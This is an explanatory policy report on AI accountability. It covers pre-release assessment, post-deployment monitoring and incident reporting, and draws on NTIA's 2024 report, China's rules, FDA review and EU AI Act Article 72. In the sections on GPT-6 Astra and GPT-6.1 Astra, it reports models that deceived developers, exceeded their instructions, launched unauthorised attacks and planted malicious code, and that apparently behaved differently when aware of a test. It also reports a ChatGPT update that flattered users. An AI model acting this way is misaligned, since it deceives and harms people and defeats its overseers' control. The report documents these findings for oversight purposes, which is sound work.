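# AI accountability before and after release: assessment, monitoring and incident reporting

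## What the two kinds of oversight are, and how the question reached NTIA

AI accountability is the practice of making the organisations that build and use artificial intelligence answer for what their systems do. Governments pursue it mainly by requiring checks on a system before it is released to people outside the team that built it, or by requiring someone to monitor the system once it is in use. After release, they can also impose a narrower duty to notify an authority when something has gone wrong. Most people who debate the subject want some of both kinds of oversight, but they disagree about which duties should be compulsory, who should carry them and for how long.

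In the United States, much of this debate took place through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Department of Commerce agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA asked the public about AI accountability in 2023 and published its conclusions a year later in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). The report sets two conditions for accountability. Developers (whoever builds a model or system) and deployers (organisations that use one in their own work or services) must be able to assure others that the system deserves trust, and they must face consequences when it does not. The report cites the philosophers Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who describe accountability as a relation in which an agent has to justify its conduct to a forum that asks questions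 and passes judgment.

Goodman describes a chain in which information about a system (documentation, disclosures, access for outsiders) makes evaluation possible, and evaluation gives regulators, courts and customers something to act on. Because accountability requires consequences, publishing every detail of its training data does not make a company accountable if nobody can act on those details, and neither does running a test whose result changes nothing.

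Pre-deployment assessment covers any test, audit, impact assessment or certification completed before release. Before selling the first licence, a firm that makes software for sorting job applications might run it on several thousand old applications and compare how men and women fare. Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to collect and review data on how a released system performs and how people use it; the European Union's AI Act calls its own version post-market monitoring. A bank that uses software to score loan applicants might check every month how many approved borrowers have fallen behind on their payments. An incident report is a notice to an authority that a system has caused a defined harm or, in some schemes, nearly caused one. A hospital might file one after its dosing software recommended ten times the right amount of a drug, even if a nurse caught the mistake in time.

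A check called an "audit" or an "assessment" may take place before or after release. NTIA observed in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) that writers used both words without a standard definition. "Assessment" often meant an organisation's review of its own system and "audit" an outsider's review at one point in time, though either could be continuous. An impact assessment, for instance, is a structured written review of likely harms and safeguards, usually by the organisation itself. An audit in the broad sense is an examination against stated criteria, whoever does it, but Goodman uses the word only for independent examinations.

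### Drift, and what is not drift

A system that passed its tests can give worse results later because the data, the users or the surroundings have changed, which is called drift. NTIA gave drift as one reason for singling out AI, quoting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, on training data that "can change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly".

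An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a screening tool catches 90% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. A hospital adopts it during an outbreak, when 10% of the people it screens are ill. The outbreak then subsides, and that share falls to 2%.

| Per 1,000 people screened | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
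| People who have it | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 180 | 116 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 50% | about 15.5% |

If *p* is the share of people who are ill, the share of alerts that are right is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). Only *p* has changed since the day of the test. The tool and its two error rates are the same, and so is its overall accuracy, since it classifies 900 people in every 1,000 correctly in both columns. Yet a doctor who acts on an alert used to be right half the time and is now right only about one time in six. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would miss this drop. To detect it, the hospital would have to follow up the patients the tool flagged and find out how many were ill.

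A careful tester could have drawn up this table before release without knowing which column would apply to the hospital a year later. The error rates themselves can also drift, which is harder to predict. For example, a new strain of the disease might produce different symptoms, and the tool might then catch 70% of cases instead of 90%.

Problems other than drift can arise after release. One is unforeseen use, as when an insurer uses the hospital's screening scores to set premiums, a purpose for which nobody tested the tool. Another arises when the developer ships an update or a deployer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), so that the system in use is no longer the one that passed assessment. Goodman notes that fine-tuning can reduce or worsen dangers already present in the original model.

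The differences matter to anyone drafting a rule because the evidence is in different places. Drift appears in outcomes, which often only the deployer has. Unforeseen use appears in records of who is using the system and for what. Whoever alters a system knows about the change in advance, so a law can require a new assessment before the new version is released, but it cannot sensibly do so for an outbreak that fades. The developer does not always have a clear view either. NTIA pointed out that a customer may use a tool in ways the developer never intended, and that a developer who trains a tool on a customer's data may be unable to tell how the customer collected it.

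### The 2023 request for comment

NTIA published its request on 13 April 2023 and gave the public until 12 June to reply. By then, New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and the Federal Reserve had issued guidance in 2011 on managing the risks of algorithmic models. The draft EU AI Act would require conformity assessments of some high-risk tools before deployment. A high-risk system is roughly one whose errors can seriously affect people's safety or rights, as in hiring, credit or medicine, though the list varies by law.

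The request contained 34 questions, several of them about timing. NTIA wrote that the timing of an audit in a system's life affects which questions the audit can answer, how much accountability it provides and to whom. In Question 16, the agency asked at what stage of design, development and deployment audits should happen, how often, and how an organisation could put "continuous auditing" into practice. In Question 18, it asked whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should come with a quality assurance certificate at release. It also asked what audits cost, who should pay, and whether accountability practices could have any real effect without legal standards behind them.

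More than 1,440 people and organisations sent comments, and an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 of the comments came from individuals writing for themselves, nearly half of whom objected to the use of copyrighted work as training material, so the total gives a misleading picture of the debate over audits. Goodman's discussion of when and how to evaluate systems draws mostly on some 175 comments from organisations or from people writing in an institutional capacity. Industry, including trade associations, sent about 48% of these, nonprofit advocacy groups about 37%, and academic and other research bodies about 15%. A few elected and other government officials also commented.

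Industry commenters were the largest group, at just under half of the total. The commenters chose to write in, so their comments show which arguments were made but are a poor guide to how common each opinion is. Goodman is fairly careful about this and describes the points of agreement as the views of a significant plurality, if not always a majority.

### What NTIA concluded

The report came out on 27 March 2024. Goodman accepts that nobody can identify every risk before deployment, because others may fine-tune a model or use it in unintended ways. But she says developers cannot shift the whole burden to their customers, since developers make the critical early decisions and know most about the model. She also says some systems should stay off the market until an independent party has evaluated them. She wants developers to tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers to tell developers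 what it has done in use.

NTIA makes eight recommendations, in three groups: guidance, support and regulatory requirements. The sixth bears most directly on timing. In it, NTIA says federal agencies should use existing or new powers to "require as needed independent evaluations and regulatory inspections" of high-risk models and systems. Systems with a high risk of harming rights or safety, judged in the setting where people use them, should have to undergo independent evaluation or certification "in some circumstances". "For some models and systems", the evaluation should take place both before release and on an ongoing basis. That qualifier applies to both periods, so NTIA did not propose that every high-risk system be independently evaluated before release or continuously afterward.

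NTIA (2024) was less cautious in the fact sheet it issued the same day, where it dropped "as needed" and wrote that agencies "should require independent audits" of high-risk systems. Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, proposed a narrower requirement when he spoke to reporters. In Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), he calls for required audits of the highest-risk systems, such as those that directly affect physical safety or health, and compares these audits to the financial audits of public companies.

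Goodman is even more hesitant in the full chapter on recommendations, where she concedes that requiring audits of all high-risk systems may not yet be feasible, because AI auditing is immature, and that some requirements may have to start late. Certification before release gets "additional consideration" for certain high-risk systems and for sectors such as health care and finance, alongside periodic checks on companies' claims about systems already in use. Too few people are qualified to carry out the required audits, but Goodman argues that the requirement would itself speed up the growth of the profession, and that a little extra friction for companies would give oversight time to catch up. This prediction is plausible, but she sets no timetable against which to test it.

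NTIA went less far on incidents. Its seventh recommendation is for a stronger central capacity in the federal government to deal with AI risks that cut across sectors. The tasks of this capacity "could include" keeping registries of adverse incidents, high-risk deployments and audits. The longer version of the recommendation describes a national database with a platform for receiving reports. Goodman argues earlier in the report that such a database should hold incidents as well as actual harms, because safety means more than an absence of accidents. She adds that filling it might take either incentives or mandates for deployers. She does not choose between the two, which leaves open whether anyone would have to report, and she does not say how quickly reports would be due.

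### Legal force, and what happened after January 2025

NTIA's recommendations were not binding. Most were for other agencies to carry out, and Goodman acknowledged that some of those agencies would need new powers first. Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, written by lawyers in private practice, told companies that the report pointed to disclosure and audit requirements they might face in the near future. NTIA promised in its fact sheet to work with other parts of government in support of the recommendations.

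That promise lasted about ten months. Hogan Lovells' *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI* quotes NTIA's description of its recommendations as a "natural follow-on" to President Biden's policies, which included Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress; the Council on Foreign Relations dates the repeal to his first day in office. Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register on 31 January 2025, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

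The NTIA report contained no rule for the Trump administration to repeal, and the agency had opened its inquiry six months before Biden signed his order. The web page for NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) was still up in April 2026, with no notice of withdrawal. But as the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* recounts, Trump's plan for AI called for a review of existing policies that hinder the technology, and the White House science office began that review in September 2025 with a request for information. In December 2025 another executive order set up a process for identifying state AI policies that the administration might challenge.

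Federal policy in the autumn of 2026 rested on agreements with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House presented an industry accord on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) classes the accord, which concerns the safety of the most capable models, among that month's voluntary measures. Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and states and private litigants were acting without Congress.

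## The case for assessing AI systems before release

Supporters of assessment before release argue first that some harms cannot be undone. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the bank can still lend the money. But if a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, withdrawing the model will not remove the pathogen. Monitoring would show the developer what had happened, but too late to protect the victims.

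A developer also has the most power to fix a system before anyone else depends on it. At that stage the developer holds every copy and can retrain the model or drop it without disrupting any customer. After release, other firms may have built products on the model, and withdrawing it would break those products. Regulators also have more leverage before release, since a company waiting to launch has good reason to answer their questions quickly.

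Assessment before release also has a definite end, because someone decides by a set date whether the system passes. A company that passes knows it has met its obligation, whereas somebody has to pay for monitoring for as long as the system is in use. A definite end is less of an advantage for a product that changes every few weeks, since a certificate covers only the version the examiners saw.

Irreversibility does most of the work in this argument, as a rough inequality shows. Let *p* be the chance that a new system has a dangerous flaw, *d* the chance that tests find it, and *H* the harm the flaw would do in spite of monitoring. If *C* is the cost of testing and delay, the gate is worth having when

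*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Suppose *p* is 2% and *d* is 50%. The gate is then worthwhile only if the harm, *H*, is more than 100 times the cost of the gate. For a chatbot with a minor flaw that the developer can fix within a day, *H* is small and the gate may well not be worthwhile. For a flaw that could help someone kill thousands of people, even an unreliable test is worthwhile. Nobody has good estimates of *p* or *d* for the most capable models, so the inequality is more useful for deciding which kinds of system need a gate than for judging a single system.

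### What commenters asked NTIA to require

The organisations that favoured pre-release checks in their 2023 comments to NTIA disagreed about how strict the checks should be. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, wanted certification before release. Microsoft proposed licences for foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build products on) and for infrastructure providers, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*.

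Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) sets out the most detailed scheme. Governments would first pay for better tests of dangerous abilities, such as deception and acting autonomously. They would use the results to set a risk threshold, and every model would then have to be tested. A model below the threshold could go on sale once it was verified to meet existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators, who would review the model before any release. Anthropic also wanted to require external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to provoke harmful behaviour, before advanced systems are released.

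Anthropic acknowledged several obstacles. Nearly all skilled red-teamers worked inside private AI companies, so Anthropic wanted good outside testing to exist before the law required it. Tests were also slow to build. Seven doctoral students and a professor had needed six months to produce one set of questions about social bias. A model may also contain dangerous information that red-teamers fail to extract.

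The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that was then developing tests for dangerous abilities, told NTIA that testers had to look beyond a model's intended use. A company may sell a model as a programming assistant, but a criminal who buys access will not keep to that use, and a tester who tries only the advertised uses will learn little about what the criminal could do. Testing for other uses takes much more work, because there is no complete list of uses for a general-purpose model.

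In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI saw a role for voluntary commitments on testing the models of the time before deployment. For future models more capable than any already shown to be safe, it suggested that developers might need a licence, as in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. The licence could require them to assess risks before deployment.

OpenAI would have required the licence for creating such a model, so developers would have needed it well before release. Anthropic similarly proposed that developers register large training runs confidentially with their governments before starting them. There is good reason to start this early, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that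 the company now makes models pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as people intend) before it uses them widely in-house. He also asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, a considerable change from the voluntary commitments of 2023.

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI would all find it easier to get a licence than a small competitor would, so there is reason to look closely at how they would draw the threshold. This advantage does not make their argument about irreversible harm wrong, and OpenAI asked for careful scoping so that other companies could still compete.

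BSA, a trade group for business software companies, asked in its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* for a federal law requiring developers and deployers to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses. But it opposed mandatory outside audits. It objected to their cost and said there were few standards to audit against and no professional body to discipline auditors, so a company could choose whichever auditor used the most favourable criteria. This was a fair description in 2023. California's legislature was still trying to address these problems three years later, when it passed a bill to register AI auditors and set rules for their independence, which Lehane endorsed. BSA's alternative has a similar weakness, however. Companies would keep their assessments confidential and simply certify that they had done them, so customers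 could not tell a thorough assessment from a poor one.

### Open-weight models

The case for assessment before release is strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, suspend users, issue a fix or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies other people hold. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune the model to remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. In the inequality above, *H* becomes all the harm the model will ever do, because monitoring by the developer would not reduce it.

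OpenAI faced this problem in July 2025, when it postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, in *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), classed the episode as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had been harmed. Before publishing the model that August, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it on biology and hacking tasks to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This is the kind of test ARC advises, and it is probably the most informative kind for open weights, though here OpenAI was testing its own model.

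BSA told NTIA that requiring the originator of an open-source system, or a contributor to one, to monitor downstream users "would generally not be workable". This is a sound objection to a monitoring duty, but it also supports assessment before release, because if nobody can monitor the copies afterwards, the developer's last chance to prevent harm comes before it publishes them. The objection is stronger for a volunteer who contributes a small component and cannot know which system it will end up in. A rule could exempt such people by applying only to models above a certain level of capability.

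How confident a developer should be before releasing a model's weights is harder to settle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, told NTIA that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that the weights will not cause harm. MIRI thought the models of the time were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but wanted to set a precedent for later ones. In July 2024, NTIA decided that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government keep watching for signs that restrictions are needed.

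Open weights have benefits that a strict pre-release gate would sacrifice. Lehane argues that open models help with cybersecurity and suit organisations that must keep their data in-house, and that most of them compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. He also expects open models from around the world to approach today's frontier. If so, one country's gate might only delay the spread of a dangerous ability until a developer elsewhere publishes a comparable model. Even a few months' delay could be valuable if defenders used it to patch vulnerable systems, though less valuable than prevention.

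### Three gates in operation

Governments already run several kinds of pre-release check, three of which differ a good deal in who tests the system and what happens if it fails.

| | US and British testing institutes | China's rules for generative AI | US review of medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government staff, by agreement with the developer | The company or a firm it hires, and then officials | The manufacturer, whose evidence officials review |
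| What they test | Dangerous abilities and safeguards of general-purpose models | Whether training data and answers break content rules | One product for a stated medical use |
| Can the government refuse release? | No | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes |

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It was created in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, a step Goodman welcomed, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023. In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards.

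On 2 June 2026, President Trump added a second American channel for assessing AI models before release with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Ropes & Gray still considers the order significant, and its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

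The White House had finalised voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities by early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). But outsiders could not judge the tests, because the framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Some secrecy about the test questions is reasonable, since publishing them would help developers train models to pass and might help hackers. The case for keeping the programme's rules secret seems weaker. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the order, the Federation of American Scientists argues that people should be able to verify the evidence for AI's high-stakes results rather than having to trust institutions.

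The day after Trump signed the order, OpenAI proposed a firmer approach in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint would make a stronger CAISI the government's main institution for frontier safety and make CAISI's evaluations mandatory for the most capable models. However, the agency's role would be "to conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations — not to approve or block deployments", according to the blueprint as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

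The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found another gap in this plan: a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore not delay any releases. A mandatory test would still give officials early warning and might embarrass a company into waiting, even if officials had no power to block the release. But it would only partly meet the standard that Goodman set for NTIA, in which accountability needs consequences.

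### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of tests stopping a release came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Overstepping instructions is especially dangerous in a model that people leave to work alone.

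OpenAI itself decided to scrap Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but thinks a government should decide such cases. He points out that OpenAI abandoned the launch a day before its developer conference, while some users were promising to switch to a competitor. A company under that pressure might decide differently next time, and a rival that is further behind has more to gain from taking the risk. OpenAI planned to keep working from the same base model, and in November it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

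The case is good evidence that tests before release can find serious problems and that a company will sometimes make real sacrifices to act on them. It is much weaker evidence that companies' own release checks are reliable, as the model's predecessor shows. On 7 August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model and would expand its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Less than four weeks later, it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that included alignment tests by Britain's AISI. The model went on sale that month.

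AISI published further findings on 28 September, the same day that OpenAI confirmed it had shelved the newer model. Jackson recounts that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It also invented identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result hard to interpret because models may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. However, AISI's Robert Kirk noted that the model also attacked targets it had described as real. AISI could publish these findings but had no power to keep the model off the market.

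### China's assessment and filing rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Earlier rules on recommendation algorithms give a company ten working days after starting its service to file, but regulators expect providers of public chatbots to complete their assessment and registration before launch.

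A 2024 technical document, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, set out the assessment. The company had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and breach of copyright. Reviewers would draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a company could not pass with a chatbot that refused everything. Officials also put their own questions to the model before registering it.

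By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, so the review process can handle many products. But it serves a different purpose from the one commenters proposed to NTIA. Much of the test concerns political content, and a model could answer every question acceptably and still be good at hacking. The rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they appear to do little about a developer that posts its weights online. China's system is evidence that a government can require chatbots to pass a review before release without stopping their development, but it does not show that the review reduces catastrophic risk. A test for that purpose would need a pass rate far above 90%.

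### FDA review and planned changes

Goodman observed that some sectors already require evaluation before release. Medical devices are the best-developed American example. A manufacturer cannot lawfully sell most AI diagnostic tools until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised them. The manufacturer runs its own tests and submits the evidence, and the FDA can ask for more or refuse authorisation. The FDA's task is easier than CAISI's because each product has a stated use, such as finding signs of stroke in brain scans. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, often without a new trial on patients.

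Critics of pre-release approval say it freezes products that should keep improving. If every retraining of a diagnostic model needed a new application, manufacturers would leave old versions in use longer than is good for patients. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by allowing predetermined change control plans, under which the FDA approves certain future changes in advance. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later.

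The hospital screening tool from the drift example can show how such a plan works when a new strain of the disease cuts the share of cases the tool catches from 90% to 70%.

1. When the manufacturer first applies, it lists the changes it expects to make. One of them is retraining the tool on patients with new strains.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, setting out which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the tool, and what result counts as a pass. Here the retrained tool must catch at least 90% of cases and wrongly flag at most 10% of healthy people, in a sample that played no part in the training.
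3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorises both.
5. When the new strain arrives, the manufacturer retrains the tool and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer records the results and releases it without a new application. If it catches 92% of cases but wrongly flags 14% of healthy people, it has failed and the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

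A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changes under the plan must stay within the device's intended use, so the manufacturer could not use the plan to turn the tool into a product for setting insurance premiums.

This is a good reply to the objection about freezing, at least for products whose makers can say in advance what they will change and how they will check that it worked. It would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because an update may add abilities that nobody predicted. The plan also depends on someone noticing that the tool has started to miss cases, since otherwise the manufacturer has no reason to begin step five.

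Recalls give some idea of how many faulty devices pass FDA review. Lee and colleagues, in a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or about 6%. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were present from the start and that fuller testing might have caught some of them. The researchers highlighted the lack of clinical testing under the 510(k) route. These counts are an imperfect measure of faulty devices, because an FDA recall can be as minor as a software correction, recently authorised devices had had little time to be recalled, and devices with undiscovered faults are not counted.

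## The case for monitoring AI systems throughout their use

More than half of the device recalls that Lee and colleagues counted came over a year after the FDA authorised the product. Someone had to monitor the devices in use to find those faults, whatever their origin.

Several groups put this argument to NTIA in 2023, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington. Its *CDT comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* (2023) describe tests before release as useful but insufficient, because they may not capture how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. For example, most language software learns mainly from English text, so a tool that did well in testing could misread an asylum application written in another language. An immigration office that never checked the tool's results in that language could go on wrongly rejecting people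 for years.

The applicants might not report a problem either. The Center for Democracy & Technology points out that people often do not know an AI system played a part in a decision about them. A job applicant may be told only that she was not selected, not how the software scored her or anyone else. Complaints are therefore a poor substitute for monitoring by someone who can see all the results.

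Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Comments from Researchers at Boston University and University of Chicago*, wanted developers to publish, before release, specific claims about what a system does, so that outsiders could keep checking those claims as the system changed. After any change, even a repair, the developer would have to show again that the whole system met its specification, since changes can have unexpected side effects. The researchers wanted several independent parties to do the checking in public, but a company can easily prevent this. One of the researchers had studied where YouTube's recommendations lead people, and could not extend the work because YouTube blocked the automated tools it needed.

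### The limits of a clean test

Even a large test can miss failures that matter once millions of people use a system. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* each time someone uses it. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

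(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, that allows up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer cannot tell from these tests. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of public use. Real users also change their habits, and some try to make the chatbot fail, so the true limit is probably higher than the one calculated here.

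Monitoring provides far more data than testing before release. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, which makes 100 dangerous answers a day. A test of 10,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of producing even one. A developer that reviews a random 1% of each day's conversations will see one a day on average, and will almost certainly find one within a week if its reviewers can recognise dangerous answers. Over that week, however, the chatbot will have given about 700 of them. That may be tolerable for bad cooking advice but not for help with a pathogen, so testing before release is still necessary. Testers can also search for rare failures deliberately, which is much faster than sampling ordinary questions but does not show how often the failures will occur in use.

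### Recurring external audits

Scholars who study AI audits distrust one-time certification, partly because a company that is already certified has less reason to keep improving. An auditor who returns can check whether the company fixed the problems identified in the first audit.

*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, followed up an earlier audit of commercial face-analysis software. The first audit had found that products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When new versions were tested more than a year later, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points at all three companies. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, got 31% of the same group wrong. Nobody had measured Amazon's earlier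 versions, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that the first audit led to the improvements. Much of the effect may have come from bad publicity, which a confidential audit would not have produced. Raji and Buolamwini later joined Sasha Costanza-Chock in calling for laws that require independent audits against clear standards and disclosure of the main findings.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The Center for Democracy & Technology saw a risk that platforms would hire the most lenient auditors. Many people with the right expertise work for the platforms or recently left them, while academics and campaigners are more independent but lack the money and staff for a thorough audit. The centre suggested letting audit firms see confidential material and having outside experts check the firms'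 work. This seems sensible, though it would make each audit more expensive.

### Correcting a system already in use

Finding a fault helps only if the developer can act on it. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out the options for the most capable models in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). A developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone may use the model, switch off a feature, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. They want developers to decide before release what would trigger each step, who may order it and how to warn businesses that depend on the model. Without such a plan, a developer may hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of customers rely on.

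Canetti and colleagues were blunter and wanted developers to commit to fixing faults as soon as they became known, or else to taking the system down. Fixing faults that quickly is hard to reconcile with their demand that developers verify the whole system after every repair, since verification takes time. The partial restrictions that O'Brien and his co-authors describe would help, because a developer could turn off the faulty feature while checking the repair. None of these steps works on copies of an open-weight model that other people hold.

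In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The company's tests had looked good, but none measured flattery. Users noticed the problem within days, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The episode is good evidence that testing can miss faults and that a developer can reverse them quickly. It is weaker evidence that companies' own monitoring catches such faults, since the public did much of the detecting.

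### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers (its term for developers) of high-risk systems to monitor them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the text of this requirement as amended in July 2026.

1. The provider must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks.
2. Throughout the AI system's lifetime, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance, in order to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or elsewhere. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. Police forces need not hand over sensitive operational data.
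3. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The European Commission must issue guidance on these plans, with a template.
4. A provider that already has a monitoring plan under certain EU product-safety laws may add the AI elements to it, if the result protects people equally well. Some financial institutions may do the same for systems such as credit scoring.

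Article 72 does not require the provider to publish its findings or hire an outsider to check them, but other parts of the Act give national authorities powers to act once they learn of a problem. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that an authority that finds a system in breach must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Under Article 82, the authority must also demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, so having passed the original assessment does not exempt a system.

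The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the third paragraph. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The new text requires only guidance, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 to give companies more flexibility, and a hospital tool and a hiring tool do need different plans. But a binding template would have made it easier for authorities to compare plans and notice any that lacked detail.

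Sources conflict on whether Article 72 already applies. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a general postponement for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when Article 72 and Article 73, which covers reporting serious incidents, begin to apply to AI in regulated products. The structure of the amended Act supports the August 2026 date for both groups of systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while the Act in general became applicable on 2 August 2026. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover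 them.

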